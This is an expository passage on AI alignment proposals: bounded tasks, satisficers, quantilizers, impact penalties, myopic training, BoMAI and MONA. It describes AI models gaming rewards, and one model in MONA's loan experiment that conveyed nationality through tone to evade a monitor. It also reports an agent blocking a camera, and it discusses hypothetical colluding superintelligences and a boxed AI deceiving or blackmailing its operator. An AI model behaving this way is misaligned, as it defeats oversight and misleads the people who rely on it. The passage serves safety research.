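Suppose each of five critics has a 60% chance of reporting a flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance may be as high as 40%. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer has to count several copies as one source of information.

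Filling several roles with copies of one model matters more now than it did in 2019. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. But Drexler also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, and companies now sell general-purpose models that translate, write programs and plan journeys. A customer who uses one such model for all four roles loses most of the diversity that the scheme relies on.

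Yudkowsky doubts that even diverse systems would stay honest if they were superintelligent. Each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate with one another, and join them if the chance was high enough, even if the designer had tried to make cooperation unattractive. Drexler thinks people should have something like a theorem before dismissing such a promising approach. Yudkowsky doesn't offer one, and he grants that some possible group of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. Neither has settled the question for superintelligences. For systems nearer to human ability, Drexler's conditions seem likely to help, since human auditors work on similar principles.

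Even a perfect division of roles would not stop someone from building a dangerous agent on purpose. Drexler describes a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He thinks such agents would give people little that services couldn't, but he also thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that highly capable services will come first and that defenders will use them to prepare. Safety then depends on whether services do come first and on how well people use the time.

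### Choosing without a goal

Services are one item on a list in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah first thought the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, but he came to believe that much writing on AI risk relied on the unstated assumption that an AI would maximise something over the long term. He argued that a programmer can write an algorithm, even a very intelligent one, that selects actions without searching through them and rating their consequences. He also denied that coherence arguments show that an agent must have goals.

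One of his alternatives is an AI that follows instructions in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to take them too literally. If its owner asked for coffee and then changed her mind, it would let her cancel the order, even though the coffee would then never arrive. It would learn and follow human norms. Shah thinks norms are probably much easier to infer than values, because most people seem to pick them up very accurately.

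He also suggests an AI designed to accept correction, along lines Christiano has developed. His version of Drexler's services has a planner and an executor. Developers train the planner to produce a good long-term plan within an hour. The executor works on the next step for an hour, then leaves instructions for the step after that.

One example discussed below Shah's post is an imitator, which does what it predicts a person would do. Shah considers this a borderline case because a goal drives the behaviour, but the goal belongs to someone else. A commenter added the example of a question-answering system that would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess, without considering the answer's effects. Such a system could not set out to deceive anyone, since deception requires predicting how people will react.

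Most of these designs can be redescribed as maximisers. The obedient assistant, for example, could have the goal of following orders without doing anything that people would reliably call crazy. Shah doesn't want developers to build that version, because a slight error in the goal could be disastrous. He wants the caution to be part of how the system reasons, but says he doesn't know how to build such a system. Imitation is a more definite proposal, but a faithful imitator of a ruthless person would be ruthless.

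Shah's conclusion is therefore about what is possible. He thought it quite likely that a superintelligent AI would be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. One commenter added that the alternatives would have to be both safe and efficient, and that competition might push them back towards goal-directed agents. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped developers could be persuaded of this.

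### Why a fixed goal would arise at all

The usual argument that an AI would protect its goal compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that cared only about paperclips would likewise refuse to have its goal changed. nostalgebraist accepts this but points out that it explains only why a mind with a fixed goal, which he calls a wrapper-mind, would keep that goal, and not how the mind came to have a fixed goal in the first place.

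Humans, the only known beings with human-level intelligence, are not wrapper-minds. nostalgebraist describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of spin glasses at thirty. The child didn't need to foresee or approve of the adult's interests. A wrapper-mind that began with the child's interest would keep pursuing an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever, even with abilities far beyond an adult's. nostalgebraist thinks that trained models generally aren't wrapper-minds either. The exceptions are systems like the Go program AlphaGo, whose developers deliberately put a neural network inside a search for winning moves, though that network plays well even without the search.

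Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, has described how values that depend on the situation could develop without a fixed goal. He thinks a learning system acquires a wide range of such values, which changes with experience. Suppose a woman has learned not to steal and to be kind, and has to choose a charity. Her existing values give her little guidance, so she considers the utilitarian principle of doing the most good. That principle also applies to stealing, so she compares it with her older values in the cases they cover. Where they clash, she amends the principle, restricts it to charity or gives it up. Pope expects AI systems to develop similarly by default. He also thinks an AI could share some human values without sharing all of them, so a small mismatch need not be disastrous.

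People are good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't require a fixed ultimate goal, but weaker evidence about minds that can redesign themselves. Pope himself thinks that if the parts of a mind were intelligent enough, they should agree on a joint policy that makes the whole act as though it had one utility function. This is close to Bensinger's bargain between the two Alices, and it suggests that a mind's dependence on the situation may be temporary.

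People, or an AI that wasn't a wrapper-mind, might also build one if they wanted some purpose pursued as effectively as possible. nostalgebraist stresses that almost every other agent would have a reason to prevent this, since a wrapper-mind's goal would suit nobody else. Still, people have built dangerous things before despite having reasons not to. nostalgebraist doesn't claim that other kinds of superintelligence would be safe, only that losing our place as the dominant species would be much less bad than sharing a world with a wrapper-mind.

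### Goals that an agent can revise

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), disputes the step that nostalgebraist accepts. He argues that a general AI might not keep a final goal its developers gave it, because what it takes the goal to mean depends on what it believes about the world. Suppose an AI has to maximise the number of paperclips, and has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. If the AI decided that a bent piece of wire isn't a paperclip when nobody can ever use it as one, it would have a reason to stop well before using up the paper and the people.

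Totschnig thinks precise technical language would not solve the problem permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, an AI ordered to collect phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, would have to decide whether to follow the order as its writers understood it or as they would have understood it if they had known more. Courts face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

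Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would drop a goal if it could find no value to support it. Such an intelligence, he says, would understand what goals are and would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it.

The argument about meaning is the more convincing of the two, but it counts only against a permanently fixed goal, because an AI that reinterprets its ultimate goal still has one. The argument about authority doesn't show that understanding the demand for justification would motivate an AI to meet it. An atheist can know exactly what a religion requires without feeling bound by it, and an AI could know that people expect goals to be justified without needing a justification for its own. If it ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce, it will rank a plan to give up making paperclips near the bottom, even if it understands philosophy well.

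*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig from computer science, distinguishes goals in the abstract sense from the fixed, measurable quantity that AI researchers often call a goal. A program can maximise a number without interpreting it, whereas Totschnig's arguments apply only to a system that represents its goal as something to understand. A future general AI might well represent its goal that way, particularly if it received the goal in words.

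Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but cannot hope to keep a superintelligence under their control. If he is right, giving an AI a modest goal, such as painting one fence, would not be enough to keep it modest, because it could outgrow that goal just as it could outgrow making paperclips.

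## Bounded tasks: limits on amount, effort and side effects

Totschnig's argument concerns an AI that holds one goal long enough to reinterpret it. Developers could instead give a goal-directed AI a series of jobs that each end. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie". It carries out a command and then waits for the next one, whereas a "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky calls a genie a task-directed AGI, and he and others have tried to work out what would make a job end.

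### What a genie offers

Each job should be a bounded task, with limits on the space, time and effort it takes. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of painting every car on Earth pink, which could be a bounded task, although a very large one. Most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to *just* paint the cars. It shouldn't fill the galaxy with pink cars, paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, or build a second AI that does these things.

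Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons a genie might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. A genie can stop and ask its user what an ambiguous order means. It needs only enough ability for the job, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And explaining to an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients, though hard, is probably easier than explaining everything people value.

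Limiting an AI's ability is harder than it sounds. Arbital points out that a general intelligence doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a developer can't set the two to different levels. The owners of a genie also face more temptation than the builders of a sovereign, because it lasts for as long as they use the genie. A sovereign's builders face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have much more power than other people.

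Christiano objected, in comments on the Arbital entry, that genies would add little safety and demand too much of people, who would have to take part in every decision of any length. People would soon need AI advice to make those decisions, and the AI advisers would also need decisions from people. He proposed instead an AI that usually predicts what its user would order and does that, asking only occasionally. He expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless, because an AI can predict that a user won't order her own death without a subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito with few side effects even if it couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie.

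Christiano's point about cost seems right for any business that needs thousands of decisions a day, but it concerns who gives the orders. Each order could still be a bounded task, whether it comes from a person or from a prediction of what a person would order, and the AI would still have to recognise when it had finished.

### The cauldron

In Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital models the broomstick as a maximiser with a deadline of 1 pm. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then, and 0 otherwise. This looks like a bounded task, because there is only one cauldron, nothing after 1 pm counts, and a few buckets are enough to reach the maximum utility.

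But a maximiser ranks plans by expected utility, which here is

1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full).

The broomstick's camera might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong, so P(full) never reaches 1. Suppose that the remaining doubt is 0.001 when the cauldron looks full, and that each further bucket removes nine tenths of the doubt that is left. The next three buckets then add 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.000009 to expected utility. The gains shrink very fast but never reach zero, and the broomstick has no other use for its time, so it keeps pouring. Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips for the same reason.

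The obvious remedy is to penalize effort. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001, the broomstick stops, because the next bucket would gain only 0.0009. The penalty works even if the value placed on the cauldron is badly wrong. If a full cauldron were worth 1,000,000 instead of 1, the broomstick would pour only six more buckets before the gain fell below the penalty, because each bucket cuts the doubt about whether the cauldron is full tenfold.

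That result depends on how quickly doubt falls. Suppose instead that the doubt after n buckets is 1/n, so the next bucket reduces it by only about 1/n². If a full cauldron is worth 1,000,000 and each bucket subtracts 0.001, the broomstick would pour more than 31,000 buckets. Doubt about whether the camera is faulty may fall quickly, but doubt about whether somebody will empty the cauldron before 1 pm may fall much more slowly, and a strong enough planner might prefer to stop that person.

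The penalty also applies only to the effort it counts. Suppose the broomstick could enchant a second broomstick at a penalty of 0.0005, half the penalty for a bucket, and the second one would then pour water until 1 pm. This would remove almost all the remaining doubt of 0.001, for a net gain of nearly 0.0005. The first broomstick would therefore stop after very little work, and the workshop would flood anyway. A designer could penalize the helper's effort too, but would then have to specify which later events count as the first broomstick's effort. The work of a pump it switched on probably should count, and perhaps so should the work of a neighbour it persuaded to help.

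The parts of a single system can also pursue unbounded goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subagent that only tries to make money. The subagent might suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. Arbital likewise warns that a broomstick with a properly bounded task could still contain a process that tries to improve its memory efficiency as far as possible. An effort limit on the whole agent is therefore not enough unless it also applies to its parts.

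Telling a language model about a cost does not ensure that the model weighs it. In *SimulCost* (2026), experts reviewed language models' attempts to set up physics simulations. Some models found an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. Others stopped too soon, so the problem seems to be poor judgement about when a result is good enough, not a steady drive to do more.

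*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how a bounded reward can go wrong in training. Small agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simulated grid of rooms. They earned one reward for finishing and another, capped at 0.75 per episode, for relieving three artificial "needs". Metoyer then gave them an extra action that reset the needs to zero. Training produced an agent that solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

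The best strategy was to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Metoyer calculated that this would earn a reward of at least 1.46 in the layouts he checked, about twice what an agent could earn without finishing. But agents trained with a standard learning algorithm did not discover this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored task performance in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20. These were tiny agents in a toy world, but the results are a reason not to infer what a trained system will do from its reward formula.

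### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that he did not mean a low-effort approximation to optimising. A satisficer changes what it does next once it reaches the acceptable range.

The cauldron's utility function already has a threshold, since 90% full counts as completely successful, but the maximiser worked endlessly to make that outcome more certain. Arbital therefore applies the threshold to the plan instead of the outcome. The broomstick may accept any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95, and it stops once it has carried that plan out. A plan that gives a 97% chance of a full cauldron is acceptable, and raising the chance to 99% would not make it more acceptable. This looks like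 a task, because the broomstick can't keep improving its score by choosing ever more laborious plans.

The rule's weakness is that it sets no upper limit. Carrying ten buckets might succeed with probability 0.97, and flooding the whole workshop with probability 0.9999. Both plans pass, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world at 1.05 pm. The broomstick's choice depends on the order in which it considers the plans. If it starts with small plans, it will probably find the ten-bucket plan first. If it gets its plans from a powerful optimiser and only checks that they pass, it may never consider the ten-bucket plan.

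A plan to build a maximiser, or to become one, could also meet the threshold, so a satisficer might not stay a satisficer. Even if the agent can't change itself, the threshold only rules out plans that are too unlikely to work. Which of the remaining plans the agent picks depends on how it searches.

Developers have begun to use thresholds with language models, although for a different purpose. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for choosing model outputs that maximise one main objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping other objectives above minimum thresholds. This allows different thresholds for different users without retraining the model. But the main objective remains open-ended, and the paper leaves to future work whether the method reduces the harm from optimising an imperfect score too hard.

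### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to deal with the extreme plans that a satisficer lets through. It needs a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human would take in the same situation, each with its probability. It also needs a fraction, q. The algorithm, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, runs as follows:

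1. Rank the actions in the trusted distribution by expected utility.
2. Keep the best fraction q of them, measured by probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

Suppose a sorcerer's human apprentices are equally likely to follow any of 10,000 plans for filling the cauldron, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the 100 plans most likely to fill it and picks one of them at random. If only the surest plan floods the workshop, a maximiser will choose that plan, while the quantilizer has a one in a hundred chance of choosing it.

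This random choice gives the quantilizer a guarantee. An action that survives the cut has its trusted probability divided by q, and any other action has probability zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. This inequality holds for every possible measure of harm, so nobody has to describe the disaster beforehand, which is a major advantage over listing forbidden outcomes. MIRI adds that no other method achieves higher expected utility under the same limit on harm. A quantilizer will also seldom hand its job to a maximiser if humans would almost never do so, even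 though delegating may be a good way to reach a threshold.

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens for ambitious tasks. If one human plan in a billion would cure cancer, q must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of picking it. The guarantee then allows harm to rise a billionfold, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. A quantilizer is therefore more reassuring for tasks people could already do fairly well than for the feats that make superintelligence attractive.

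Another problem is that the trusted distribution will usually be a model trained to imitate people, and the imitation may be imperfect. Suppose people would never take some harmful action, but the model gives it a chance of one in a thousand because its training data were too limited to rule it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take the action one time in ten without violating its guarantee, which is relative to the model's behavior rather than people's.

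*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry about a method related to quantilization. When AI companies train language models with rewards, they penalise a model for departing too far from an earlier version that only predicts text. A good predictor has to remain uncertain in a situation it has never met, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. But strategies for getting nearly the maximum reward are often simple. Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple, unprecedented event, an agent can follow such a strategy while incurring only a small penalty, however safe the people it learned from. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

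They then trained the language model Mixtral with rewards and found that it did exploit the fact that the original model still gave simple behaviour some probability. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this keeps the guarantee, but nobody can yet run such an imitator at a useful scale.

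Repeated use is the other limit. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a one-in-a-million risk adds up to about 1%, but a one-in-10,000 risk adds up to about 63%. The problem is worse for plans with several steps. For example, a disaster might require three unusual steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, so that they take all three once in a million attempts. If each step looks useful enough to be in the best 1%, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will take all three. Sampling a whole plan at once would keep the risk below one in 10,000, but that requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

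The nearest tests on current AI models concern a cruder method called best-of-N sampling. A model generates N answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so this method makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, much as a quantilizer with q = 1/N would. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that when the score is imperfect, selecting more strongly for it can produce answers that score well but are poor. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noise, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. Results got worse once N went above 16.

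*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar effect in models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. As N grew, the winner was more often a candidate that the scorer had overrated. The researchers then picked the winner at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds, which is much closer to Taylor's idea. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of its tasks safely, and with 75 candidates the better settings raised that by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when the preference for higher scores was very weak, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error.

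The results support Taylor's view that optimising less can be safer when the objective is imperfect, but they also show that someone has to decide how much to optimise. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI should therefore be limited. For a quantilizer, this would mean setting q cautiously and accepting that it will often be less useful than it could have been.

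### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads work on agents that have no quantity to maximise in the first place. In the design of Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, of whom Heitzig is one, the user names several quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. For example, a shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of oranges and apples, at no more than a euro each, sets the aspiration

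o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10,

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples, neither of them negative, and c is the cost in euros. Eleven oranges would be a failure, not an even better success.

The agent first calculates which totals it could achieve from each situation. At every step, it assigns each candidate action its own aspiration, then chooses an action at random, with probabilities set so that the average falls within the acceptable set. After acting, it uses the outcome to work out what to aim for in the remaining steps. With a single quantity, the agent balances an action that would overshoot against one that would fall short. Suppose a broomstick should pour 10 litres on average, and one action leads to 14 litres and another to 8. It takes the first with probability ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔, since ⅓ × 14 + ⅔ × 8 = 10.

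Dima and colleagues prove that their agent always fulfils an achievable aspiration if its model of the world is right. But the aspiration of 10 litres applies to the average, so the broomstick in the example pours either 14 or 8 litres, never 10, and a plan with equal chances of 0 and 20 litres would also satisfy it. One remedy is to prefer actions that make the total less variable. Another is to set aspirations for the probabilities of events. The user could then ask for at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1% chance of a flooded workshop, which would fix the gap in the satisficing rule for any harm the user thought to name.

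Many plans will usually satisfy an aspiration, so the design guards against harms that nobody names by letting the agent use other criteria to choose among them. These include staying close to what people normally do, or avoiding situations from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, which would bring back the problem they want to avoid. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

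That is reasonable for shopping, but it would fail if Bensinger is right that most plans for achieving a hard enough goal involve gathering power, because a random adequate plan would then probably be dangerous. The guarantee also covers only small worlds that the agent can model completely and in which no situation recurs. Early experiments suggest that agents could learn the necessary estimates in larger worlds.

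Developers can give a language model a range as its goal without building a new kind of agent. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how models behave with such goals in simple text simulations that ran for many steps. In some simulations, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, while random changes pushed the quantity away. The model received a score at every step, which fell if the quantity overshot the target.

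*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes tests of two models. Both mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control. When they had two, they often did well for a while and then began to push one quantity far beyond its target, sometimes neglecting the other. One model consumed more at each step than it had at the step before. In a related test, with two goals that brought diminishing returns, a hint to balance them helped a great deal but didn't prevent every failure.

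Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that the models have an underlying bias towards maximising a single thing. They also suggest that a model which has repeated an action many times may start to imitate its own record. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a model that understands a bounded goal and pursues it competently for many steps may still stop pursuing it later, so a short test would miss the failure.

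### Charging for side effects

Each of these designs limits how much an agent wants or how hard it tries, but a small effort can still do a lot of damage. An impact penalty addresses the damage directly. According to Arbital, "bad impact" is a complicated idea because it depends on everything people value. The hope is that "big impact" is simple enough to define, and that an agent that avoids all big impacts will avoid the bad ones too.

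Attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022) developed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. A robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room becomes slightly less able to achieve every goal that involves the card, so it receives a small penalty even if nobody mentioned credit cards.

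The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to N, and a harmless action a₀, usually doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to achieve on goal i if it took action a in situation s. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum in the denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. The table applies the formula to the broomstick, with invented numbers, two auxiliary goals and λ = 1.

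| Plan | Task reward | Ability to keep the books dry | Ability to sweep the hall | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry ten buckets | 0.97 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Flood the workshop | 0.9999 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Enchant every broom in town | 0.9999 | 18 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The buckets score highest by a wide margin. Enchanting every broom scores badly because the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. But the result depends on λ. At λ = 0.01 the penalties hardly matter, and the broomstick enchants every broom in town. At λ = 25 the penalty exceeds the reward even for the buckets, so the broomstick does nothing.

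Turner tested the method in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares. Agents avoided side effects and still did their jobs even when he generated the auxiliary goals at random instead of choosing ones that resembled what people care about. This is probably because breaking or blocking something interferes with many goals at once. The method also worked in larger simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

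A penalty for change needs a baseline to measure the change from, and each choice of baseline has its own defects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the main baselines. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the penalty also covers changes that the agent didn't cause. The agent might then stop people from changing anything, and Arbital describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an AI freezes everything within reach. If the baseline is how the world would have gone had the agent never acted, a robot that has saved a vase from falling might break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot's help.

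The usual answer is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then never penalized for doing nothing, or penalized repeatedly for one action. But the baseline also includes the effects of the agent's past actions. If a broomstick had set off a flood by mistake, the penalty would give it no reason to stop the flood, since the flood would continue if the broomstick did nothing.

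Another problem, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the formula protects the broomstick's options instead of the librarian's. Both auxiliary columns in the table describe what the broomstick could do. If it locked the librarian out of the workshop while it worked, its own ability to keep the books dry would stay the same, so it would incur no penalty. Turner hopes that an agent that preserves its ability to serve many goals will also be able to serve the right one when people correct it, but that helps only if people can still correct it.

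A clever agent might also treat the penalty as one more thing to optimise. Arbital describes an AI that edits people's brains so that they don't notice its effects, and another that works as hard as it can to reduce its impact to zero, with strange results. Its contributors want "mild optimization", in which the AI would paint one car pink with a reasonably small footprint, decide that this was good enough, and stop. They list this as an open problem. An obvious approach would be to combine an impact penalty with a quantilizer or an aspiration, so that the agent didn't search very hard for loopholes in the penalty.

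Tests on language models have used simpler penalties, because nobody can calculate everything a language model could achieve. Overman and Bayati replaced the abilities in the formula with scores from a group of overseers, which substantially reduced unethical acts in text-based adventure games without lowering the models' rewards. Their method raises λ after something goes wrong and lowers it when things go well, so it can hold the rate of small harms near a chosen target but would react too late to prevent a first disaster.

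Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised a small language model during training whenever it issued a destructive command, such as deleting files or dropping a database. Destructive actions fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66, and the model took about three times as many productive actions as before. It succeeded at only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have had to give up useful work. The penalty also covered only actions that a program could recognise as destructive, a much narrower range than Turner's formula is meant to cover. In separate tests where Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, the models failed every task in every run, because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid the penalty.

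## Limits on time horizon and on resistance to shutdown

Developers can also limit how far into the future an agent's goals extend. Arbital's broomstick poured until its deadline of 1 pm, but it had no reason to do anything that would help only after that. Researchers call an agent "myopic" if it counts only near-term rewards, often those of a single episode (a stretch of activity with a definite end). Gathering power usually takes time and brings its benefits late, so a myopic agent has less reason to do it.

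An agent with a short time horizon may still have some reason to seize control of its own reward. If it could succeed within an hour, it would gain from doing so even in an hour-long episode. A short horizon also seems to rule out long projects, such as the biological research in Soares's example.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to prevent a myopic agent from affecting the outside world while it can still gain reward. Their hypothetical agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets it problems and rewards its answers. It maximises only its total reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI can't affect anything outside until the episode is over, so taking over the world would earn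 it no reward, even if it knew exactly how to do it.

BoMAI learns partly by handing control to a human mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. The rest of the time, it plans using whichever model of the world it considers most probable. Cohen and colleagues prove two things about it:

- In the long run, its reward per episode is at least about as high as the mentor's would be.
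- The probability that it eventually becomes unambitious, and stays so, can be brought as close to 1 as its designers like, if they penalise models of the world heavily enough for using memory.

The memory penalty is meant to keep BoMAI from adopting a false theory, such as that its reward depends on a record outside the room that someone could alter later. That theory could fit everything BoMAI had observed, and it would give BoMAI a reason to care about what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues assume that any such theory, if it predicts well enough, takes more memory than the true one because it has to describe more of the world. As a rough check, they looked at the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. This is weak support because it concerns environments in general, while the proof needs a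 claim about one kind of mistaken theory.

The proof also covers only the long run, and no real computer could run the algorithm. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible because the mentor could demonstrate the effect of opening the door in a few episodes.

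BoMAI would still have a reason to deceive the operator, since an answer only has to convince him. Cohen and colleagues reply that people could try again after such a failure. Operators who discover that an answer was wrong can ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, which would make them better judges. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it wouldn't care enough about the outside world to call the damage off. But it could cause damage only through what the operator did after leaving, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing. This works if he recognises the threat, but not if he carries a harmful design out of the room believing it is good. BoMAI would have nothing to gain from that harm, however.

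The room also limits the work. BoMAI could prove a theorem or design a bridge, but it couldn't run a laboratory.

### Foresight from an overseer

Researchers at Google DeepMind have a way to train myopic agents for longer work outside a box. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole episode. Under the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, training scores each action only on

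immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer can ask the agent to explain itself, or even spend weeks studying one action, but must not wait to see how the action turns out.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests score 0.8 and thorough ones score 0.9, but the program then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.8 and 1.5, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step by comparing only the scores for the tests, 0.8 and 0.9, so it favours thorough ones. The model may know that easy tests would help it later, but MONA never rewards it for acting on that knowledge.

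Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The model had to write ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial; for example, every test might have the same right answer. The programs passed these tests but did badly on better, held-back ones. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, although it had the same sources of feedback.

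In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The researchers gave it two applications from teachers with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, identical except that one teacher was Welsh and the other English. It praised the Welsh teacher's "very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned that the English one had "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made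 no difference to its results.

The remaining experiment used a simulated room with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended once the camera detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even then, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

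Approval can bring back the problem that MONA removes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen decision-making model and scored the summary by how well the resulting decision turned out. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its results. Similarly, if an AI model with long-term goals of its own does the approving, training will favour actions that serve those goals, however myopic the training is. The agent also still gains from misleading the overseer about the current step, and it can cheat within a single step, for instance by writing a program that lists the expected answers.

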